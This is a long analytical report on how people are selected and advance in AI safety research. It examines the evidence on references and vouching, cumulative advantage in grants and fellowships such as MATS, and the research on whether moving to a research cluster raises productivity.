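QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), an evidence summary for child welfare agencies, describes the link between references and job performance as moderate. A 2005 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Williams put the correlation at 0.29 after statistical corrections. At that correlation, an employer who always chose the candidate with the better reference from a pair would get the better worker about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to *Reference Checking*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, references predict performance better than years of education or experience, but less well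 than tests of cognitive ability.

There is less evidence on recommendation letters. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) discusses a meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues in which the largest calculation used 16 studies and most used only five or six.

Lado's own meta-analysis found that references mainly reflect general mental ability and experience, which an employer can learn about from a test and a CV. If references rarely contain anything else, the case for using them to judge honesty or discretion is weaker than it sounds. But Lado could analyse only what earlier researchers had measured, and suggested looking for other traits. The studies also cover ordinary references, so they probably understate what an employer learns from a referee it knows well. MATS's records show where referees worked but not what they wrote, so they can't settle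 the question either.

Older research that Lado reviews also found that references did not predict performance when they came from a supervisor who had known the employee for less than two months, from a different occupation, or from a different country. If that still holds, a career changer from Nairobi is at a double disadvantage, although her old manager could still say whether she was honest.

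### Reference letters in South Africa

Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, tested whether references from people unknown to the hiring employer have any value. They designed a simple form for former employers to rate a worker's skills, and asked young unemployed South Africans to get one filled in. For those who did, they sent 2,050 applications for entry-level jobs such as cleaning, driving and call-centre work, including the form in only some of each person's applications.

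Employers responded to 6.7% of applications with the form and 4.2% of those without it. The whole gain went to women, whose response rate roughly doubled. Applicants had also taken a maths and literacy test, but employers never saw the results. Without the form, applicants at the 90th percentile were 1.8 percentage points more likely to get a response than those at the 10th. With it, they were 6.3 points more likely. The form therefore helped employers pick abler people rather than just making every applicant look better.

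About 11% of the forms gave top marks in every category. The applicants they described had done best on the test, but employers seldom offered them an interview, presumably because the praise seemed too good to be true. An employer who knew the referees' standards could have judged whether the marks reflected excellent work or a generous boss, so this result supports the case for calibrated references.

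In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues encouraged a random half of 1,267 job seekers to get a reference. Three months later, 11.7% of the women who had not been encouraged had work, and the share was 5.9 percentage points higher among the women who had. The researchers found no benefit for men, and the effect for men and women combined was too small to distinguish from chance.

These were low-skilled jobs in a country where few applicants use references, and a maths test cannot show whether referees recognise honesty or research talent. Still, the experiments show that a reference can be informative even when the employer has never heard of the referee. An AI safety employer could send a similar form to an applicant's former manager at a bank or a hospital. A fixed set of questions may also be fairer. Researchers have found more hedging and faint praise in letters about women than about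 men, but the bias did not appear when referees answered a structured questionnaire.

Many outsiders may also be able to get better references than they realise. Only about 4% of the South African job seekers with work experience had a reference letter, and 86% said they had never asked for one. When Abel and colleagues encouraged them to ask, employers almost never refused.

### Three references that repeat one opinion

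Employers typically contact three referees, reasonably assuming that three opinions are better than one. How much better depends on whether the referees formed their opinions separately. Suppose three researchers in Berkeley all praise Owen, but two have barely worked with him and are mostly repeating what the third told them. The employer then learns little more from all three than from the third researcher alone.

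The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Ability again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the employer's bar is an expected ability of 1. Each reference equals the candidate's true ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of *r*, three references are as informative as 3/(1 + 2*r*) independent ones. The table shows what an employer should conclude when the three references average 1.5.

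| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent references | Correct weight on the average | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Three independent references would put Owen above the bar. If the correlation between them is 0.8, they are worth little more than one, and he should fall short. An employer that wrongly treats them as independent will hire him anyway. The same mistake can lead an employer to reject a good candidate when three people repeat one person's bad opinion. Employers can avoid this by asking each referee what they saw for themselves and when, and by giving little weight to anything they only heard.

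### Friendship, silence and the right to reply

Independent opinions are hard to find in a field where people also socialise and live together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most Bay Area safety researchers have close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Excluding everyone with a personal connection would exclude most people who know the candidate's work. The hiring manager who compared sectors prefers to hear from them and give their opinions less weight the more they stand to gain.

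Some referees know something bad about a candidate but don't disclose it, because the candidate might find out or might review the referee's grant application next year. Organisations also sometimes agree to stay silent. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005) notes that government employees who settle a dispute may receive a "clean record", which makes later references less reliable. An employer who hears nothing bad about a candidate should therefore find out whether the referees were free to disclose it.

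When criticism does get through, the candidate usually can't answer it. Suppose a former colleague tells an employer that Ruth abandoned a project. She may have left because the funding ended, or the colleague may be confusing her with someone else, but she won't get to explain. One person who often receives backchannel requests in the effective altruism community thinks these requests have become more common and can bias hiring. This person now turns down most requests, and usually asks whether the hiring manager can get the candidate's consent.

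Asking for consent is fairer, but it loses some of the candour that makes private references useful, because a candidate with something to hide can refuse. An employer could compromise by telling all finalists that it may speak to people they haven't named, and by raising any serious concern with the candidate without revealing who reported it. The candidate could sometimes still identify the source, because some incidents have only one witness.

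### An assurance about Sam Bankman-Fried

One well-documented vouch that failed in the surrounding community was for a business deal rather than a job. In March 2022, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, texted Elon Musk to suggest that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, might help him buy Twitter. The messages became public that September through the pretrial exchange of evidence in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk (Fortune, 2022).

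Musk first asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", and MacAskill put his wealth at $24 billion. When Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Musk agreed to an introduction based on that answer. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

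MacAskill's answer was about commitment to a cause and didn't mention how Bankman-Fried treated other people's money. Musk did not ask how MacAskill knew Bankman-Fried or what he had seen. MacAskill also had a conflict of interest. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) describes him as an adviser to Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund. He disclosed the connection, calling Bankman-Fried his collaborator in his first message and mentioning the fund soon after, so Musk could have discounted the praise.

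Nothing in the messages suggests that MacAskill was insincere, and he was risking his own reputation. That risk discourages people from lying, but they can still be wrong. The vouch did limited damage here because it only secured a conversation. According to Axios, Bankman-Fried backed away from the deal after he and Musk spoke by phone. The case can't show how often vouches fail, since sound ones rarely end up in court records. It suggests that a hiring manager should ask about honesty and commitment separately, because a referee who admires a candidate's goals may assume the candidate is honest.

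### Earning a reputation in public

People without a well-placed friend can still become known through their work. Much discussion of AI alignment takes place on LessWrong, a public forum, and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, new members of the Alignment Forum need "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough. The suggested way to earn that trust is to post a lot of excellent alignment research on LessWrong.

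This rule helps strangers in one respect, since a good post from Nairobi counts regardless of its author's job title. But existing members still decide whose posts are excellent, and they may not know of a researcher who publishes only at academic conferences. Regular posting also takes unpaid time, which someone with savings or a grant can find more easily.

A co-author can also tell an employer how a person handled a failed experiment or a disagreement about credit. Readers of the paper learn much less, because they can't tell who did what. A junior researcher's reputation may also depend heavily on one mentor, whose opinion other reviewers may not share, as MATS's records suggest.

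A stranger with a strong public record may still be at a disadvantage to an acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that vetting someone he knew was much easier than vetting "literally a random person from the internet". He did not claim that the people he knew were better.

Readers of public work can see whether a writer concedes errors and treats critics fairly, but not whether she keeps secrets. She could demonstrate discretion by finding a weakness in a company's model, reporting it privately and waiting for a fix before publishing. Someone at the company could then vouch for her, even if they had never met.

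### What the law allows

British law gives candidates little access to private references. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts references given in confidence for employment from the usual right to see one's personal data, so neither the referee nor the employer has to disclose them. Other data protection rules still apply, so an employer who keeps notes of a private call needs a lawful reason to hold them. A referee who gives an honest opinion to an employer with a legitimate interest in it has a defence to a defamation claim, called qualified privilege, unless the referee acts maliciously. Since the House of Lords' 1994 decision in *Spring v Guardian Assurance*, a former employer can also be liable for a careless reference that stops someone from getting a job.

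American law on references varies by state. QIC-WD explains that a wave of lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly over defamation or privacy, led many organisations to stop giving references or to confirm only that someone had worked there. Many states then passed laws to protect honest references given in good faith, but employers have been slow to relax their policies. People who check references also have some protection against privacy claims if they ask only about the job, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board. Excessive praise is legally risky too, because American referees can face claims for injuries caused by someone hired on their negligent recommendation (FedSmith, 2007).

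In both countries, a candidate can hardly sue over a remark she never hears about. American employers who buy a report from a credit agency must share it with the applicant and let them respond to anything negative, but a hiring manager who phones a mutual acquaintance has no such duty.

### Security clearance as an alternative

Governments assess trustworthiness more formally. For the higher levels of clearance, American investigators check an applicant's finances, criminal record and foreign connections, and interview people who know the applicant, including some the applicant did not name. These interviews are backchannel references, but they are part of a procedure with written criteria. The US government generally gives rejected applicants an explanation and lets them appeal. Britain's independent appeals panel, however, does not hear cases from new recruits.

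Security clearance is fairer to outsiders in one way, because an applicant with no friends in AI safety can pass the checks. It is harder on foreigners, who may fail the residence rules however good their reputation is. Small non-profits mostly can't use it, since an applicant needs a sponsor with government work that requires clearance. Investigators look for signs that a person might betray a secret or give in to blackmail. They do not assess whether she is a good researcher or takes the risks of AI seriously, so even a government institute that vets its staff has to learn those things from tests, interviews and people who have worked with her.

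## How early success builds on itself

A mentor can vouch only for people who got the chance to work with them. If a fellowship accepts one of two equally good applicants, the one accepted leaves with a reference, some contacts and perhaps a paper, all of which help with the next application. This process, called cumulative advantage, could turn a small early difference or plain luck into a large gap between two careers.

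### Credit for people who already have it

The sociologist Robert Merton named this process the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown scientists for comparable work. His main evidence was Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one publish together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. The laureates had benefited from this themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate it, but their impressions can't show how large the effect was.

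Recognition also brings better facilities, which help a scientist do more good work. And a fixed number of places can separate people who are almost equally good. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Merton lists Descartes and Molière among those who never got one. The last applicant to get an offer from a MATS stream may likewise be barely better than the first on the waiting list.

Junior scientists who publish with a famous co-author may at first get little credit. But the laureates thought that those who later did good work alone also got more credit for the earlier papers. A fellow whose only paper has a well-known mentor as co-author therefore has good reason to lead the next one herself.

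### Two equal researchers

The simplest model of cumulative advantage, known as a Pólya urn, leaves out ability. Suppose Mei and Jonas have one success each. Opportunities arrive one at a time, and each person's chance of getting the next one equals their share of all successes so far. Each has a 1/2 chance of getting the first. If Mei gets it, she has two of the three successes, so her chance of getting the second is 2/3. She therefore gets both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Jonas also gets both with probability 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability that they get one each.

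The same pattern holds for any number of opportunities *n*. Each order in which Mei gets *k* of them has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*, so every total from 0 to *n* is equally likely.

In the long run, Mei's share of the successes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. It is above 75% a quarter of the time and below 25% another quarter, so half the time one of them gets more than three-quarters of the successes, although they began as equals. If a coin toss decided each opportunity instead, the chance of either person getting more than 75 out of 100 opportunities would be less than one in a million.

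Early luck matters most. Whoever gets the first opportunity ends up with two-thirds of all opportunities on average, and is ahead 75% of the time. If Mei and Jonas are level after 50 opportunities, whoever gets the next one can expect a long-run share of only about 51%. Luck also matters less if both start with a longer record. If each started with ten successes, one of them would end up with over 75% of opportunities only about 2% of the time.

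Now suppose that success does not build on itself. Mei has a fixed chance of getting each opportunity, which depends on how able she is compared with Jonas, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Every sequence of wins and losses is then exactly as likely as it was with the urn, so nobody could tell from the two careers alone whether the early winner was lucky or better. To find out, researchers need cases where something close to chance decided who succeeded first.

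### Dutch researchers on either side of a cut-off

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch competitions in which recent PhDs apply for early-career grants of €250,000. Applicants who score above a strict cut-off get a grant, and the rest don't. Those just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so which of them win is close to random. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

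| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Won, as a share of those who applied | 44% | 25% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Part of the 16-point gap in later grants between winners and losers exists because some losers did not apply again. If 59% of the losers had applied and succeeded at the same 25% rate, about 15% would have won instead of 10%, closing 30% of the gap. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' 44% rate, they would have closed about half of it. Most of the losers who didn't apply had neither left academia nor moved abroad.

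The rest of the gap came from winners' greater success when they applied. Better research does not seem to explain this, because Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cut-off, either before or after the grant. The first grant may have impressed reviewers or given winners more time to write a good proposal. Not counting that grant, narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers over eight years, a difference of about €180,000.

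The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Other researchers repeated the analysis with about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of those who won an early grant and 18% of those who did not went on to win a later one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one. Using a model of all the applicants, the researchers also estimated that early winners were more likely to apply again but did not get better scores from reviewers. The evidence that early failure discourages people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it biases reviewers against them.

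### A prize and the papers that came before it

A prize could also change how people judge existing work. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had chosen for a prestigious appointment. The appointment comes with a large research budget, which could improve a scientist's later work, so the study looked at articles published before the appointment. It paired 3,636 of these with articles by scientists who had won lesser prizes early in their careers. The two articles in each pair came from the same journal and year, and had about the same number of citations until the appointment.

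The effect was small. Articles published two or more years before the appointment gained little or nothing. Those published the year before it received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched articles, which averaged 68. That would move a typical article from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

Prestige made more difference when readers had less information to judge an article by. The gain was about twice as large for articles in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for articles on new subjects and for younger or less eminent winners. But the matching was weakest for the most recent articles, which had little citation history, so some of the extra citations may reflect better work that the selection panel had spotted early. Azoulay and colleagues found that members of the scientific elite from which the panel came were not responsible for the extra citations.

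A fellowship's name should therefore help a new AI safety researcher most before she has papers for employers to read, much as agency membership helped oDesk workers most before they had their own ratings.

### People who narrowly failed and carried on

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to find the opposite of cumulative advantage. The study compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss increased the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's grant system by about 13 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-missers' papers over the next five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

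This could be a selection effect. If less promising scientists gave up after a near miss, the rest would look better even if none of them had improved. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the narrow winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until the same share of each group remained. The near-missers still did better, so they concluded that failure had probably made some people stronger.

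However, their test can miss a strong selection effect. Suppose each group has 100 people, ranked from 1 (best) to 100 by the quality of their future work. In one group, 70 narrow winners stay, regardless of rank, but in the other only the best 58 near-missers stay. Removing the worst 12 of the 70 winners leaves 58 people in each group, but the winners' average rank is about 42 and the near-missers' is about 30. The researchers who used data from six funders also found that near-missers who reapplied had more citations in the years between the two applications. The difference disappeared when they included people who had not reapplied. Selection is therefore the more likely explanation.

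The Dutch and American results are compatible because they cover different people. Bol and colleagues counted everyone, including those who never applied again. Wang and colleagues mostly followed people who stayed in the system, and among them the gap in funding from the agency disappeared in the second five years. Early success seems to help partly by keeping people in the competition, and there is little evidence that it improves their research. Someone who narrowly misses a grant learns almost nothing about how her ability compares with that of the narrow winners, but she may give up because of it.

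### From a first course to mentoring others

A common route into technical AI safety starts with an introductory course such as BlueDot's, followed by a research programme such as SPAR and then a more selective fellowship such as MATS. A mentor's reference then helps the fellow get a job, and some former fellows become mentors. MATS gives several examples on its website. Naci Cankaya had a mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, and is now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nina Panickssery wrote an award-winning paper as a result of MATS, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored several cohorts at both SPAR and MATS. Because mentors help choose new fellows, early decisions about whom to admit also affect who makes those decisions later.

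According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research placement, checks applicants' references with their initial application, before any technical assessment. A strong reference from a mentor at one career stage may therefore give an applicant an early advantage in selection for the next.

The first selective stage can be the hardest. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, but it admits over 80% of its fellows to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A fellow can therefore get up to 15 months of supported research, while an equally able person who just missed a place may get none. The high extension rate isn't necessarily unfair, since MATS has seen the fellows work for 12 weeks by then.

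However, most fellows do not go through a series of fellowships. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did one afterwards. The true shares are probably higher, because people often leave less selective programmes off LinkedIn. Repeat fellowships may also be uncommon because one is enough to get many people a job. Still, the figures suggest that these programmes are open to people who have not already done one.

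An invented example shows how discouragement could matter. Suppose a former fellow has a 30% chance of success in each hiring round and enters up to three rounds. An equally able person who missed the fellowship has a 20% chance in each round and gives up after two. The former fellow has about a 66% chance of getting a job, and the other person has a 36% chance. If the second person were willing to enter a third round, her chance would rise to about 49%, so giving up early accounts for over 40% of the gap.

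Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who nearly won do not conclude they have no chance. AI safety fellowships could easily do the same. At MATS, returning applicants do better than first-timers, although this may be a selection effect.

### What former fellows report

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between late 2021 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent research often depends on short grants, which one respondent found too stressful after years of applying for jobs. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned career capital that employers could easily recognise. Sixty-three percent had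 met a research collaborator through the programme, but 15% had made none of the types of connection the survey asked about.

Only 46% of those eligible answered the survey. If half of the others were also working on alignment, the true share would be about 63% rather than 78%. The field and the programme have also changed a lot since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

A survey in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 responses, and MATS analysed 106 of them. Respondents gave these explanations of how the programme had helped them.

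| Explanation | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The written summary puts connections and a stronger CV first and says that respondents named skills less often. In the counts, however, skills came first, although a lead of two mentions over a stronger CV means very little. Connections and references were mentioned 45 times in total, but people could evidently give more than one answer, so these mentions may come from far fewer than 45 people. The counts suggest that skills, credentials and contacts all mattered to many former fellows, but don't show which mattered most. People may also misjudge why they got a job, because they seldom hear what a referee said or why the employer chose them.

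The survey's employment figures are less reliable. They list 94% of one cohort's respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at a leading AI company. Some employers could count as both, but the written summary gives a much lower range for the share at safety organisations, so the categories are probably faulty.

MATS often says that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. In a recruitment notice, MATS says this figure covers people who finished before 2025, and that 10% of them have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Clay also arrived at about 80% for the nine fellowships, but quickly and without formally defining AI safety work. Both figures leave out people who wanted to enter the field but didn't get a fellowship.

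Anthropic's programme leads more directly to a particular employer. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. In an earlier job description, Anthropic said over 40% had received full-time offers and that strong performance might show that a fellow would suit the company. The figures are compatible, since they cover different cohorts and some people turn down offers. The placement evidently also works as a long job trial. But the fellows had already passed technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and many might have got a job at Anthropic by applying directly.

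### Separating selection from effect

Suppose a fellowship accepts 100 people and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 70 would have done so anyway, the fellowship changed the careers of 10. If only 20 would have, it changed the careers of 60. The alumni figures are the same in both cases, and a programme can improve them by being more selective, even if its teaching has no effect.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides some direct evidence of selection. It used information from four cohorts' applications to predict which fellows would publish after the programme, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 (0.5 is chance). In the two cohorts that had reviewers' scores, the score for an applicant's earlier publications was the strongest predictor. MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them, which exaggerates their accuracy. Even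 so, some of the papers that MATS lists among its achievements probably came from people who would have published without it. Alumni partly disagree, as 78% said in the 2024 survey that their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme.

MATS could get a better answer by comparing, for each research stream, the lowest-ranked person who got an offer with the highest-ranked person on the waiting list, and following both for several years. Some people on the waiting list will get a place later, but the comparison should still group everyone by their original offers, because otherwise the group that missed out would lose some of its keenest members.

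The results could also show how a fellowship helps. If fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place did equally well on an anonymous research task, but the fellows got more jobs, the likely reason would be the fellowship's name, references and contacts. If the fellows did better on the task, they probably learned something from the fellowship. If the applicants who missed out got fewer jobs mainly because they applied for fewer, encouraging them to keep trying might help as much as adding places.

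Many applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS would join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure the value of MATS over the next best option, which is what an applicant choosing between programmes needs to know. It would provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who might have succeeded anyway. One cohort would also be too small, because with 50 people in each group, even a difference of 70% against 50% working in AI safety would barely be statistically significant. MATS would need to combine several cohorts, or several fellowships would need to share their records.

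## Research on whether moving to a cluster makes people more productive

People who move to the Bay Area or London differ from those who don't, much as fellows differ from rejected applicants. Suppose a small city has 100 researchers, 20 of whom write four papers a year while the other 80 write one. Ten of the 20 move to Berkeley and keep writing four. A survey would find that movers write four papers a year and those who stayed write 1.3 on average, even though moving changed nobody's output.

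Comparing each person's work before and after a move controls for this difference in ability. But people often move because their work has started to go well, and they might have improved anyway. A new local grant programme, for example, can also both attract researchers and help them. The more convincing studies therefore use events that the researchers did not choose, such as the collapse of a big employer or the death of a colleague.

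Someone who moves might do more or better work, find a job that suits them better, or get more notice for the same work. All three would help the person who moves, but being noticed helps the field only if that person is better at the job they get as a result than whoever would otherwise have had it. Most of the research measures output.

### Inventors in larger clusters

The best-known estimate comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which uses American patents filed between 1971 and 2007. Moretti defined a cluster as all the inventors in one research field in one city, and split the credit for each patent equally among its inventors. He then compared each inventor's output when their cluster was larger with their output when it was smaller, allowing for differences between firms, fields and cities.

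His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that a 1% larger cluster went with about 0.07% more patents per inventor. For one person, the predicted output after a move is their current output multiplied by the ratio of the new cluster's size to the old one's, raised to the power 0.0676. For example, a researcher in Leeds might write two papers a year and have 20 people in her specialism nearby, while London has 400. London's cluster is 20 times larger, and 20 to the power 0.0676 is about 1.22, so she would write about 2.45 papers a year there, or roughly one extra paper every 27 months. If London had only twice as many people as Leeds, her output would rise by about 5%.

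Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak was the main high-tech employer. Digital photography ruined Kodak's business after 1996, and by 2007 Rochester's cluster had shrunk by 49.2%. Local inventors who worked outside photography at other companies had no part in Kodak's mistakes, yet their output fell by 20.6% relative to that of inventors in other cities.

That drop is suspiciously large, because with an elasticity of 0.0676, halving a cluster should reduce output by only about 4.5%. Kodak's decline may have hurt other Rochester inventors in ways unrelated to the number of inventors nearby, for instance by reducing business for local suppliers or weakening the city's finances. The Kodak case is decent evidence that losing a dominant employer harms its neighbours, but it covers only one city and is a poor guide to how much one person gains by moving.

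### Errors in the evidence on movers

For several years, economists commonly treated Moretti's result as established. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a 2024 working paper, cites it for the claim that large clusters make inventors more productive rather than attracting inventors who are already more productive. In July 2026 the American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, printed a comment on it under the same title by the economist Michael Wiebe. Wiebe (2026) found serious mistakes in both tests Moretti had used to argue that cluster size caused the higher productivity.

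In one test, Moretti followed inventors who moved between cities to see whether their output rose only after the move. If cluster size matters, inventors who move to a much larger cluster should gain more than those who move to a slightly larger one, and those who move to a smaller one should become less productive. Moretti's calculation did not include how much each move changed cluster size. When Wiebe included it, he found no effect.

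The other test dealt with local influences, such as subsidies, that could increase both the number of inventors and their output. Moretti predicted each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors whom firms employed in other cities, since those changes should be unrelated to local subsidies. But he had not sorted the data by city, so his program subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of measuring how each city changed over time. Correcting this error made the estimates statistically insignificant.

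These null results don't prove that clusters have no effect. Wiebe points out that the data may record moves that never happened, which would hide a real benefit. For example, his appendix shows that the dataset assigns Fremont, California, to three different city codes, so an inventor who never left Fremont might appear to have moved. It also shows that Moretti's program removed "Jr." and "Sr." from names, which merged at least one pair of inventors into a single person.

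The main estimate also applied only to the top 10% of inventors by lifetime patents. For the other 90%, Wiebe found an elasticity of −0.0346, meaning they produced slightly less in larger clusters. The table shows what the two figures would imply if cluster size were the cause.

| Size of new cluster compared with old | Change in output, top 10% of inventors | Change in output, other 90% |
|---|---|---|
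| 2 times | +5% | −2% |
| 20 times | +22% | −10% |
| 100 times | +37% | −15% |

The last column doesn't show that moving will harm the work of a newcomer to AI safety. Most of the negative effect came from the smallest clusters, and the estimate for the largest quarter of clusters was positive but uncertain. The two groups also partly reflect how inventors' careers turned out. An inventor who moved to a big cluster and did well there is more likely to be in the top 10% than one who moved and struggled, and nobody can know in advance which group they will be in.

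Producing more patents doesn't necessarily mean producing better ones. Moretti reported that patents from larger clusters received more citations, but this result depended on how he handled patents with none. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, he added 0.00001 before taking logarithms. This made going from no citations to one count as much as a 40,000% increase. Using a more suitable method, Wiebe found that citations per patent fall as clusters grow. He suggests that big firms, which tend to be in big clusters, may file weak patents for use in lawsuits. AI safety researchers don't have that reason to publish weak papers, but they may have other reasons.

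In his post *Moretti replication published in AER* (2026), Wiebe tells readers "don't update too much on this paper". He says Coefficient Giving originally hired him to extend Moretti's work because it informed the organisation's grants on housing policy.

### What a newcomer does for the people already there

A cluster might benefit from new arrivals even if the arrivals gain nothing themselves. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, examined 9,178 moves by leading American inventors between 1977 and 2009. They predicted these moves from differences in state income tax on high earners. If New Jersey raises its tax, some of its inventors will leave for California for reasons that have little to do with how well Californian research is going.

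One additional arrival raised local inventors' patenting by about 6%. The gain was 4% among locals who neither worked for the same organisation as a newcomer nor shared a patent with one. Useful knowledge therefore seems to spread beyond formal collaborators. The economist Alfred Marshall suggested this in 1890, when he wrote that the mysteries of a trade are "in the air" in places where it is concentrated.

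The 6% figure can't apply to the largest clusters. The area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, received about 22 top inventors a year, and at 6% each they would have more than doubled everybody else's output. The estimate probably describes smaller places, where one excellent person makes more difference. If something similar holds in AI safety, a senior researcher who moves to a city with ten others in the field might raise the output of the researchers already there by more than one who moves to Berkeley. Murata and Nakajima did not measure how moving affected the inventors' own output.

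### When colleagues leave or die

If good colleagues nearby make scientists more productive, losing those colleagues should make them less productive. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics from German universities. According to Onozuka's 2012 summary of the research, between 13% and 18% of university researchers lost their posts within two years, and those dismissed had better publication records than average. Some departments lost more than half their scholars while others at the same university lost nobody. These differences depended on the ancestry and politics of the staff, not on whether a department's research was already in decline.

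In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used records from 1925 to 1938 to study physicists, chemists and mathematicians whose departments had lost colleagues. He found no evidence that those who remained became less productive, even when the colleagues they lost were very distinguished.

That is strong evidence against a large benefit from sharing a department, at least for established scientists in the 1930s. The dismissals may also have freed laboratory space and money for those who stayed, which could have hidden some of the harm from losing colleagues. A department is also much smaller than a city, so the finding doesn't show whether scientists learned from people elsewhere in the city.

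In an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a professor's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. He also found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students, who did not yet have a professional network outside their university. Most people considering a move into AI safety are more like these students than like the professors.

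Later research on scientists' deaths also suggests that close collaborators matter more than neighbours. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had not died. The bereaved co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

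Co-authors at the same institution as the scientist who died fared no worse than those elsewhere. Closeness in subject mattered more. The quarter of co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's saw a drop of 12.2%. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, measured closeness from the papers that collaborators published and cited. They also found that only the co-authors closest in ideas had a significant drop in high-quality work after a death.

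The finding about distance is weaker than it looks, because a death affects people at the same institution in several ways. They may lose a daily source of ideas and a protector in disputes over laboratory space, but the institution may also give them extra help. Azoulay and colleagues could observe only the combined effect. Everyone in the study had already written a paper with the scientist who died, so the results suggest that distance need not weaken an existing collaboration, but they can't show how easily two people in different cities would have started one.

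Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether eminent scientists had helped their co-authors mainly through influence. If so, co-authors' output should have fallen more when the scientist who died had recently helped to award government grants, or had connected many researchers who would not otherwise have met. Neither made a clear difference. Output did fall more when other scientists had cited the person who died more heavily, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas affected co-authors more than losing the scientist's influence. The study measured publications rather than careers, so influence over who gets a job could still be important.

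### Chance meetings, shared offices and remote teams

Living near other researchers could help by making unplanned conversations more likely. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) used smartphone location data to detect when workers from different Silicon Valley companies were in the same place, and checked whether those companies cited each other's patents more often. Companies that already work on similar things will arrange more meetings, so the researchers used the movements of people at neighbouring businesses to isolate chance encounters. These encounters led to more citations.

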